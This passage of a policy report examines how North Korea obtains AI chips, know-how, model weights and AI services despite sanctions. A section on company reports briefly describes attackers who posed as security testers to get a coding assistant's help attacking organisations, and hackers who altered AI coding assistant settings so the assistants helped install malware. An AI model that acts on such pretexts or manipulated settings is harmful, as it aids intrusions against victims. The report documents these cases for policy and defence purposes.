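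The second report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), covers hacking and IT work from January 2024 to September 2025. It alleges that North Korea sent IT workers to at least eight countries and that most of the workers, between 1,000 and 1,500, were in China. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mostly in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. According to the report, North Korea relied heavily on Chinese infrastructure, financial institutions and intermediaries to launder the money, and used at least fifteen Chinese banks.

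The report also describes North Korean officials using stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency, in deals for military equipment and copper. This gives some support to Kim Min-jung's account of brokers who buy chips for North Korea with cryptocurrency, though it does not show that anyone has paid for chips this way.

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Koreans work in China. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. Most do jobs unrelated to AI. The few in IT bring in far more money each. An IT worker in China or Russia may earn up to $10,000 a month, while the average North Korean labourer in Russia generates about $7,500 a year. North Koreans in Russia also build military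 drones at factories in Alabuga, where they could plausibly pick up manufacturing knowledge.

The upper estimate for China is three and a half times the lower one, which suggests how little outsiders can see. The team draws on public sources and on intelligence from its members, which readers cannot check. For the 2025 report, it also had data from companies that trace cryptocurrency and investigate hacking. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activities. The team also does not need to agree its wording with Russia or China, as a UN panel would.

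The team has no UN mandate, however, so it cannot make requests in the Council's name or submit findings to the Committee as the Council's own experts. Its main tool is publicity. Before publishing the 2026 report, it notified 35 countries and offered to highlight the efforts of any that investigated or sent workers home. China has little to gain from praise by a group of American allies. North Korea called the report illegal and described its labour programme as legitimate cooperation under treaties with other countries, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026).

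Members can act on the findings through their own laws. In October 2026, the eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, as reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). They do not regard this as a full substitute for UN monitoring. The eleven governments urged the Council to restore the Panel with its former strength and structure, which Russia could also veto, in a September statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

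### China's own controls and its objections to American ones

China has most of the legal tools it needs to enforce the UN bans. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use goods, technology and services. It lets the government ban exports of controlled items to particular countries or buyers. Exporters also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that someone may use it for weapons of mass destruction. The law also applies to Chinese citizens and companies that provide controlled items to foreigners, so it partly resembles the American rule on deemed exports.

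China's Commerce Ministry has issued separate notices to carry out the UN resolutions on North Korea. In September 2013 it published a 236-page list of dual-use items banned from export to North Korea. In September 2017 it ordered joint ventures with North Korea to close within 120 days. In January 2018, two weeks after the Security Council adopted resolution 2397, the ministry and the customs service banned exports of industrial machinery, vehicles and metals. On the better reading of that resolution, a trader who carries a graphics card from Dandong into North Korea breaks Chinese law, and China can prosecute the trader without accepting any American claim to jurisdiction.

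The Chinese government says that it strictly implements Security Council resolutions, but also that sanctions should encourage negotiation and that the Council should ease them for that purpose. In December 2019 China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have lifted several bans and ended the requirement to send North Korean workers home. In May 2022 both countries vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the sanctions. China thus formally complies with the sanctions while openly opposing some of them. The MSMT's figures on workers, if they are even roughly right, contradict China's claim of strict implementation.

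Beijing rejects sanctions that a single country imposes without the UN Security Council's approval, and calls American attempts to apply them in China "long-arm jurisdiction". In January 2021 it issued rules that let the Commerce Ministry forbid Chinese companies to comply with such foreign laws. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets a Chinese company sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against it.

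A supplier in China can therefore face conflicting duties. It risks a lawsuit in a Chinese court if it refuses a Chinese customer only because the customer is on the American Entity List. Refusing because the goods are going to North Korea, however, complies with both Chinese and American law. Companies in China would be wise to base their North Korea checks on the UN resolutions and the Chinese notices, and to record them as the reason when they turn down an order.

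China has also responded to American chip controls with its own export controls. In 2023 it began to require licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced rules on rare earths, a group of metals with many high-tech uses. The rules would have applied even to some foreign-made goods containing very small amounts of Chinese material. This reach over foreign-made goods closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule, which China criticises. Officials would have reviewed case by case exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. China suspended the rules for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States.

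### Do chip controls weaken China's reasons to police North Korea?

Chip controls could plausibly make Beijing less willing to help with North Korea, since governments often exchange concessions on unrelated issues. In April 2017, for example, President Trump openly offered China a better trade deal if it solved the North Korean problem.

The timing gives this theory limited support. China abstained on the Panel's renewal in March 2024, five months after BIS tightened the chip rules. But it vetoed the American draft in May 2022, five months before the first AI chip controls, and it voted with the rest of the Council in March 2023, after those controls had begun, to renew the Panel for another year. Russia, which was at war in Ukraine and buying North Korean weapons, had a much more direct reason to end the Panel, and China may have decided not to oppose its partner.

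The movement of North Korean workers has not closely followed changes in US chip controls. MSMT reports that many went home between 2023 and 2025, while the controls were tightening. New workers were already arriving in 2025, before Washington relaxed its H200 policy in January 2026, and the team expects their number to grow. North Korea's long border closure during the pandemic probably affected these movements more than any American rule did.

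China has reason to tolerate some trade with North Korea because it wants to avoid a collapse there, but it also has reason to restrict that trade because it dislikes nuclear tests near its territory. It supported the harshest resolutions in 2016 and 2017, after a series of nuclear tests and missile launches, even though its trade relations with Washington were already getting worse. Chip controls may give Beijing another reason to stop the smuggling of H200s, since Chinese companies cannot use the ones that go to North Korea, though this reason does not apply to old gaming cards.

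The case of the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE is the strongest evidence that American pressure can help. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of almost $1.2 billion for sending American technology to Iran and North Korea. In 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved and cut it off from American parts. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and got its supply back only after it paid another $1 billion, replaced its leadership and accepted outside monitors. The pressure worked because ZTE depended on American chips and could get them back by complying. A company that expects Washington to refuse it chips even if it complies does not have this reason to turn away a North Korean buyer.

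This is weak evidence of China's motives. Chinese officials have not publicly linked their border checks to chip policy, and outsiders do not know how many bags and trucks customs officers search. The Panel might have noticed a change in enforcement, but it closed only 18 months after the first chip controls began.

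## How know-how moves through joint research and remote workers

A customs officer has at least some chance of finding a graphics card being shipped to North Korea, but knowledge can cross the border in an email or in someone's head. Export control specialists call it an intangible transfer when a person passes on technology without shipping goods, for example through teaching, joint research, email or shared files.

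Hyuk Kim's *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)*, published by 38 North in March 2023, explains why such transfers are hard to control. There is no shipment to inspect, so regulators rarely notice a transfer in time to stop it. Recipients can copy the technology and pass it on at almost no cost. Knowledge also does not wear out. A P100 chip will eventually fail, but a scientist who has learned to shrink a model to fit on a phone can do so again on any later chip and can teach students how. Many countries also have no controls on intangible transfers. As an example of the danger, Hyuk Kim cites Rihab Taha, who earned a doctorate on plant pathogens in England and later headed Iraq's biological weapons programme.

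He also argues that as a weapons programme matures, it needs fewer foreign goods and more foreign knowledge, because it can use that knowledge to make its own equipment. This is probably truer of missiles than of AI. North Korean researchers will still need foreign chips to run neural networks, however much they learn, though greater skill lets them get more out of each chip.

### Joint papers with foreign scientists

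The best public measure of academic contact with North Korea is a count of joint papers. For *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, August 2024), Hyuk Kim searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed work, for North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023. He took about 800 technical search terms from North Korea's legal standards for AI vocabulary and the index of an AI textbook.

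He found 161 North Korean publications, which ranked the country 145th out of 160, close to Togo and Swaziland. China came first, with about 860,000 of at least 2.5 million publications worldwide. The North Koreans had co-authors at 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries. Chinese scientists co-wrote roughly 70 of the papers, more than scientists from any other country, and some of these papers directly involved AI. Much of the work with other countries had little to do with AI. The most active Chinese partners included several universities in the northeast, fairly near the North Korean border, such as Northeastern University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Foreign partners worked mainly with Kim Il Sung University, the National Academy of Science and Kim Chaek University of Technology.

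These numbers could be too high or too low. The search terms included general statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, so some of the 161 papers are not really about AI. But Scopus leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, which often publish AI research. Hyuk Kim also left out some terms for end uses, such as speech synthesis, on which INSS later found a good deal of North Korean research.

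Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years since 2023. The June 2026 INSS study covers newer papers, but the press reports on it are about chips and research subjects, not foreign co-authors.

The date of a joint paper also doesn't reliably show when the scientists worked together. In 2017 two North Koreans published a paper with a professor at Northeastern University in China and a scholar then at the University of Detroit Mercy in the United States. They used a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequential data, to control the speed of an electric motor without a position sensor. Leaving out the sensor makes the motor smaller and cheaper but harder to control precisely. The researchers had the joints of industrial robots in mind, and Hyuk Kim points out that such motors also drive machine tools and drones.

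The same four people had published on the subject in 2016 and credited the same Chinese grants, so they may have finished the project before the Security Council adopted Resolution 2321 in November of that year. Hyuk Kim concludes that the American and Chinese authors did not necessarily violate the sanctions. However, the resolution required states to suspend existing cooperation, not just refuse new projects, so work that began before the resolution would be excused only if it had also ended by then.

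In June 2019, a scholar at George Mason University's campus in Incheon, South Korea, published a paper with two scholars from Pyongyang University of Science and Technology. An early start is less likely to explain this paper. The three worked on software that reads printed Chinese characters, using simple methods such as k-nearest neighbours, which labels a new character by comparing it with the most similar known ones. They planned to work on verifying signatures next, but Hyuk Kim found no later paper by the three. He does not report whether any government had approved the project, though approval could have made it lawful.

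He saw no sign that any of the joint research had a direct military application. He worries instead about practical skills that a scientist could learn on a civilian project and later use on a military one. Several of the Chinese universities that work with North Koreans are on the American Entity List for their links to the Chinese military, so they may have relevant skills to share. The two papers he describes in detail are weak evidence that joint research passes on such skills, because any North Korean with access to the journals could have read about the methods. Access to a partner's data and computers may matter more. For example, a North Korean scientist could ask a co-author in Harbin to run an experiment on a server that nobody may legally sell to North Korea.

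### What a university has to do

Resolution 2321 leaves most decisions about joint AI research with North Koreans to governments, so a university has to ask its own government before it starts. An American university would normally also need authorisation from OFAC, under the ban on services to North Korea.

Before it asks, the university needs to know who its partner is. Hyuk Kim recommends checking the partner's publications and co-authors for sensitive work. In fusion research, for instance, he would worry more about a partner who had studied lithium-6, which has military uses, than one who had studied the magnetic confinement of plasma, which is civilian energy research. Such screening works less well for AI, because the same method can track a pedestrian or a tank. A university can still check where the partner works, who funds the project and what data it will use.

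If the project goes ahead, the university should write a technology control plan that sets out who may enter which laboratory, how staff must encrypt sensitive data and which subjects they may not discuss with people who lack permission. Hyuk Kim considers a plan necessary even for scholars with no record of weapons work, because the UN Panel of Experts found that North Korea orders its scholars and students abroad to report back. He traced one scholar with apparent ties to two Italian research institutes, whose permanent contact was an email address that other North Korean scholars also used. The address belonged to an information technology agency in North Korea that had the same fax number as several sanctioned organisations. Scholars may share accounts only because few North Koreans have email, but sharing still lets other people read whatever a foreign colleague sends.

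A university outside the United States also has to find out which of its equipment, software and unpublished technology is subject to the EAR. Hyuk Kim warns that merely giving a North Korean scholar access to any of it could count as a reexport.

Universities deal far more often with Chinese students and researchers, for whom the rules are looser. An American laboratory can admit a Chinese doctoral student and needs a licence only to share technology that BIS controls for China. It must also check where a Chinese partner works, because sending a server or an unpublished design to a university on the Entity List may need a licence. If the partner then passes American technology to a co-author in Pyongyang, that is a reexport, which BIS has little chance of discovering.

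### Four approaches to teaching foreigners

Countries' laws differ most in how they treat a professor explaining something to a foreign student in the same room. The table follows Hyuk Kim's March 2023 account of those laws.

| | What the law controls | Teaching a foreign student inside the country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person | An export to the student's country |
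| South Korea | Transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner, at home or abroad | A transfer, since the law names education, training and presentations |
| European Union | Electronic transfer out of the EU, and technical assistance | Not an export, but possibly technical assistance if the student is in the EU only temporarily |
| United Kingdom | Admission to sensitive courses, through the visa system | Possible only if the student has a government certificate |

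The American rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run. A foreign student can therefore use a compiled program without this counting as an export, but reading its source code may count as one. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. The South Korean law is broader in that it covers what a South Korean tells a foreigner anywhere in the world.

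The EU's definition of technical assistance depends on residence. It could cover a Chinese visitor who spends a month at a laboratory in Munich, but not a Chinese citizen who has settled in Germany. This distinction seems odd, because the resident has more time to learn and can later return to China.

Britain runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) alongside its ordinary export controls. A foreign student accepted by a university to study a sensitive subject must get a government certificate and submit it with the visa application. The university may not teach the student that subject without it. Officials make the decision and can consult intelligence that professors don't see. But they decide before the student arrives, when they know the course title and research proposal but not what the student will be working on two years later.

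American and South Korean law, by contrast, applies for as long as the student stays, but depends on the professor to notice when a conversation turns to controlled technology. A check before arrival and a technology control plan afterwards would each catch some of what the other misses. In 2006 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, issued advice on intangible transfers that included outreach to universities and checks after an export. Each country decides how much of the advice to adopt.

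### Published information and fundamental research

American export controls do not cover most academic AI research. The EAR do not apply to published information, which anyone can get and freely pass on, for example from a library, a public website or an open conference. They also exclude what a university teaches in its regular catalogue courses, so a Chinese student can take a standard machine learning course without anyone applying for a licence.

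The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion applies before publication if the researchers intend to publish the results, so colleagues of any nationality can discuss them in the laboratory.

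Research loses this protection if a professor signs a contract that lets a company veto publication. The contract may still let the company review a draft to remove its own confidential information. The exclusion also does not cover what goes into the research. If a chipmaker lends a laboratory its unpublished design files for a project on faster AI hardware, the laboratory may be free to publish what it discovers, but showing the files to a Chinese student can still be a deemed export.

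These exclusions take information out of the EAR but do not permit anyone to work with North Korea. An American professor may publish a training method that someone in Pyongyang later reads, but OFAC's ban on services applies if the professor tutors that reader. Resolution 2321 likewise covers cooperation itself, so a joint paper can fall under it even if every idea in it is already public.

This ban does little harm to open science, since North Korea accounted for about one in 15,000 of the papers in Hyuk Kim's search. Its benefit is probably modest too, because North Korean scientists can learn a lot without foreign colleagues, as the Kim Il Sung University team did when it studied the structure of LLaMA. But a joint project gives them advice on what to try next and possibly the use of a foreign computer, so the ban seems worth keeping.

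The same ban on Chinese scientists would cut American researchers off from a large part of their field, since China produced about a third of the papers in the search. It would also be unlikely to keep much from China, because both countries publish most of their academic work. It makes more sense to restrict access to equipment and to unpublished material, such as confidential chip designs. Universities still have to identify such material before a foreign colleague sees it.

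### North Korean IT workers

Hundreds of companies have hired North Korean programmers without knowing it. The workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. When one gets a job in the United States, the employer sends a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. A paid helper there keeps the laptop connected, often along with several others, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The North Korean controls the laptop from abroad but appears on the employer's network to be in the United States.

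Many North Korean remote workers are in China. Tue Luu, a researcher at the security company LevelBlue, gives two reasons in The Hacker News: China has more reliable internet connections than North Korea, and workers there can use virtual private networks to hide their location. LevelBlue described one worker who was hired on 15 August 2025 to handle customer data. The employer ended the contract ten days later because the worker's logins kept coming from China.

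Estimates of the workers' income and numbers are hard to reconcile. The US Treasury puts their income at nearly $800 million in 2024. American officials say the best-paid workers earn up to $300,000 a year. Even if every worker earned that much, it would take about 2,700 of them to earn $800 million, far more than the MSMT counted in China. Either many more people are involved, including some inside North Korea, or the Treasury's figure is too high. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026.

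The problem extends beyond American employers. In October 2026 South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case of a North Korean IT worker at a domestic company, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026). The worker had reportedly done development work there under a false identity.

### The cases of 2026

OFAC has mostly targeted the people who move the money. In March 2026 it sanctioned six people and two companies, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. The most important was Amnokgang Technology Development Company, a North Korean firm that manages teams of IT workers abroad. OFAC also named the leader of a group of workers in Boten, Laos, and a Vietnamese businessman who it alleged had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North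 Koreans.

On 28 October OFAC sanctioned ten more people and the First Financial and Technical Development Center, a North Korean organisation in Russia. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that two of the ten were Russians, each accused of handling about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for Amnokgang. CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* gives slightly lower figures for one of them. Six others were IT workers who had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025. OFAC described the people it sanctioned in March as based in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain, and its October sanctions centred on Russia. Neither round focused on China, although most of the workers are apparently there.

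American prosecutors can most easily reach the helpers in the United States. In April a court in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to almost eight, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Between 2021 and 2024, their network used the identities of at least 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 companies, bringing North Korea more than $5 million. Kejia Wang travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people abroad, including a former classmate he knew was from North Korea.

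On 13 October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* explains that these were separate operations, though some news reports treated them as one. The Ohio charges concern a scheme that allegedly earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025. The FBI seized the devices in Texas in late September, when it searched more than 40 homes. The department did not say whether it had charged anyone there.

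Police arrested the two Americans among the Ohio defendants. VOA describes ten others as Chinese nationals, though Volz calls them North Koreans living in China. Many of the ten come from Dandong, and all remain at large, as do eight people charged in the Wang case. The United States can shut down a laptop farm in Texas, but it depends on China to arrest an organiser in Dandong or send the workers home.

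### Money or technology

Most of the evidence from these cases concerns money. The Wang network earned about $50,000 per company and the Ohio network a little over $40,000, which suggests that many jobs were short or badly paid. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the state takes 85 to 90% of the workers' income. The report also describes workers who pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary. Workers who hand off the job learn little from it, so the aim in those cases is almost certainly money.

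The clearest public evidence of technology theft comes from the Wang case. Between January and April 2024, someone abroad used a company laptop to copy files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export controls on military technology. The Justice Department has not said what the files described or whether they reached a North Korean weapons institute. The court did not have to decide those questions, because the two Wangs pleaded guilty to conspiracies involving fraud, money laundering and, in Kejia Wang's case, identity theft.

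Smaller losses are probably much more common. The FBI says the workers "almost always exfiltrate data" because most have to record their screens so that their managers can monitor them. The recordings show whatever the worker had open, including source code and internal documents. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether anyone searches them for useful technology. But the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department, which according to the FBI probably runs more of these workers than any other organisation, would know what to look for. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says workers have deliberately stolen data, source code or trade secrets in many cases.

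OFAC also accuses Amnokgang of using its overseas networks to obtain and sell military and commercial technology. OFAC gives no examples in its announcement, so the allegation lacks public evidence.

None of this shows that North Korea has improved its AI through fraudulently obtained jobs. The workers mostly seek contracts for websites, mobile apps, ordinary software and blockchain projects, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. The employers in the Ohio case were in fields such as health care, retail and manufacturing. Workers in such jobs learn more about general programming than about advanced AI. A job at an AI company would be far more useful, because it could give the worker access to unpublished code and the company's rented chips. Companies with such resources have reason to check remote staff more thoroughly than the known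 cases alone would suggest.

### What employers must check

American sanctions law forbids paying a North Korean worker but does not prescribe how an employer should detect one. The FBI advises companies to combine many weak signs, since no single sign identifies these workers reliably. Before hiring, an employer can check identity documents live and compare the applicant's address, bank account and online profiles. After hiring, it can look for software or devices that let someone else control the laptop, programs the job does not require, and unusually frequent changes of bank account or address. The worker's manager and the personnel, security and technical staff should share what they notice, because each sees only some of the signs.

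One popular test is to ask the applicant to insult Kim Jong-un. In a video that spread in April 2026, a suspected North Korean pretended not to understand the request and then ended the call. The test is easy, but it fails if the worker sends someone else to the interview. According to the Ohio indictment, organisers told a helper to hire an actor for an in-person interview. The FBI has also seen workers pay Americans to take drug tests and give fingerprints for them. An employer therefore needs to keep checking that the person doing the work is the person it interviewed.

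The laptop farms have also become harder to spot. In the Wang case, at least five helpers hosted hundreds of computers between them. The FBI says that workers now spread their laptops over more homes, and the Texas searches fit this, with fewer than five devices per home on average. Three company laptops delivered to one address attract less suspicion than dozens would, because they could belong to people sharing a flat.

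Strict checks can harm honest applicants. The FBI warns that filtering people by name is unreliable and can exclude both qualified candidates and victims of identity theft. Its suggestion that employers require a US passport also needs care, since many Americans have none and US immigration law generally lets workers choose which accepted documents to show as proof of their right to work. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore treats the problem as one for recruiting and immigration compliance as well as for sanctions and cybersecurity. Employers are safer applying the same checks to everyone in a remote job.

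OFAC can impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, so an employer can be penalized even if it did not know that it was paying a North Korean worker. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. If the worker had access to controlled technology, the company may also have made an unlicensed export. Opening a file in China can count as an export to China, and showing it to a North Korean there can count as a reexport to North Korea.

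In practice, prosecutors have treated the companies in these cases as victims, which gives employers a reason to report a worker they discover. OFAC's enforcement guidelines give them another, because they reduce penalties for companies that disclose violations themselves. A company that quietly dismisses the worker instead still faces legal risk, and the laptop farm can still be used to place workers at other companies.

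## Software, model weights and AI services

A North Korean programmer who can get a remote job under a stolen identity can also open an account with an American AI company. The account lets the programmer use the company's model but doesn't provide a copy of it. This difference matters because American export law mostly regulates what one party sends to another.

### Code, weights and access

Developers first write a model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, as source code. The model's output is largely meaningless until training, when an algorithm runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed controls on weights rather than code. BIS reasoned that model designs are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while training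 the weights of a leading model requires thousands of advanced chips.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can more easily remove its safeguards. The weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Most customers send questions to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, and never receive the weights. The developer can read the questions, refuse some and close the customer's account. The EAR hardly apply to this exchange, because the customer normally receives no controlled software or technology. BIS long took the same view of rented chips. Its 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces.

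### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025 to cover the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, and 10,000 H100s would take nearly ten months.

By default, exporting the weights to any country required a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the United States and 18 close partners. Companies headquartered in those places that met security conditions could use a licence exception to keep weights almost anywhere, but not in the D:5 countries or Macau. BIS justified the strict controls by the harm a single leak could do, since a thief could copy the file without limit.

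BIS waived the control's deemed export requirement for employees of companies from the United States and the partner countries, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could have worked with the weights without a licence.

BIS also left out any closed model trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open model. It reasoned that nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Each new open model could therefore have narrowed the control, which would have covered almost nothing if open models had fully caught up with closed ones.

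Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which the law firm Pillsbury said left companies to judge the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the announcement itself counted as a rule.

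BIS formally rescinded the whole framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, and stated that it had never enforced the framework. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for model weights.

Closed weights now have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, so those subject to the EAR would presumably count as EAR99. Exporters would still need a licence to send them to North Korea, to most organisations on the Entity List, or to anyone for certain weapons and military uses. An American laboratory could apparently send its best weights to an ordinary company in Shanghai without a licence, though its commercial interests make this unlikely.

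BIS still has some control over models through the chips used to train them. In May 2025 it warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq. Under the November 2026 rule, chip exporters must also consider whether a data centre's customers are supplying models to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that the January 2026 policy's checks for chip licences include limits on transferring weights.

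### Weights that anyone can download

The exclusion for published information covers weights as well as research papers. A developer who posts weights on a public website for anyone to use takes them outside the EAR. BIS wrote this exclusion into 4E091 and added that a published model that someone trains further could become subject to control only if the additional training passes a threshold of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

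In 2025 BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now". Small companies could build products such as translation tools on them, and independent researchers could study their safety. BIS reached this judgment partly because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. That gap reduced the risk somewhat, since the most dangerous abilities would appear first in models that nobody could download.

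The strongest open models are now Chinese, which leaves the US government with little to regulate. Chinese companies train the models and publish the weights, and publication would take the weights outside the EAR even if they were otherwise subject to US jurisdiction. Anyone with an internet connection can download them, including North Korean institutes. The Chinese government could restrict such releases under its own Export Control Law, but it encourages them.

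Chips still limit what North Korea can do with model weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights alone would fill the memory of four H200s or 32 P100s. The P100 is the best server chip that North Korean scientists have named in their papers. Smaller open models need only one gaming card, and Kimsuky's private AI servers show that North Korean hackers already know how to run models themselves.

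The US government could ban American companies from publishing their model weights. A ban would achieve little while comparable Chinese models are free to download, and it would take useful tools away from researchers. The case for a ban would be stronger if an American company planned to publish a model far more capable than any other open model.

The American debate over Chinese open models has mostly concerned their use in the United States. Almost 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access to these models, according to a Chinese ministry statement in Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*. As of October 2026, Washington had chosen to ban government purchases rather than impose a general ban, as Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains. Neither policy affects what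 people in North Korea can download.

### Who may open an account

An American AI company may not serve customers in North Korea, because the OFAC ban covers services. No comparable law stops it from selling chatbot accounts to ordinary people in China, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have chosen not to offer their models in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking requests from Chinese developers in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. This ownership test is much like the one BIS applies to chip buyers.

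The Chinese Commerce Ministry calls such geographical limits unfair contract terms. According to American agencies, users in China also get around the limits through a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that pass on requests and hide where they come from.

Sanctions screening has a similar weakness. A company can check a customer's name against OFAC's lists, but a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a laptop in Texas will pass. OFAC's strict liability applies here too, so AI companies have good reason to examine customers' behavior as well as their names.

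### What the companies have found

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers were using its model, Claude, to get and keep jobs at large American companies. Some apparently could not program or write professional English without it. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding assistant to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

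Google has published several reports on misuse of its Gemini model. In February 2026 it described a North Korean group that used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including their job roles and salaries, so that it could pose as a recruiter. The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026) adds that a Chinese group posed as a security researcher to get help analysing software flaws. Google acknowledged that such research can look like ordinary professional work. A report in May described more conspicuous behaviour by the North Korean group APT45, which had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to look for security flaws, according to Zee News' *North Korean hackers using AI to find cybersecurity blind spots*.

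Outside researchers sometimes find misuse that an AI provider has missed. The security company Expel found a North Korean group using ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI code editor, while targeting cryptocurrency developers with fake job offers. Cursor blocked the accounts and their internet addresses after Expel alerted it. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026) reports that Expel saw heavy use of AI, whereas OpenAI found only limited use by a few accounts. Both may be right, because the group used several services and each provider sees only the activity on its own.

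In November 2026 Google described a case in which closing accounts would probably have helped less. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that a suspected North Korean group broke into cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe and abused AI coding assistants that the victims already had. *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how the hackers changed the settings so that the assistants helped install malware. A regional block does not prevent this because the assistant's legitimate user is the victim, so employers have to protect the settings themselves.

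These reports are useful but incomplete. The companies choose which cases to publish, and readers usually cannot check the companies' reasons for attributing an account to a particular government. The reports also don't cover anyone who runs an open model privately.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student also learns how to reach the result. 4E091 would not have stopped this, since no weights are transferred, and the student might also have fallen below 4E091's computing threshold.

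Distillation is a standard technique and not illegal in itself. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly distil American models through false or shared accounts, in breach of the terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had done this. In October 2026, according to Zhou, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude.

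The most detailed accusations come from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

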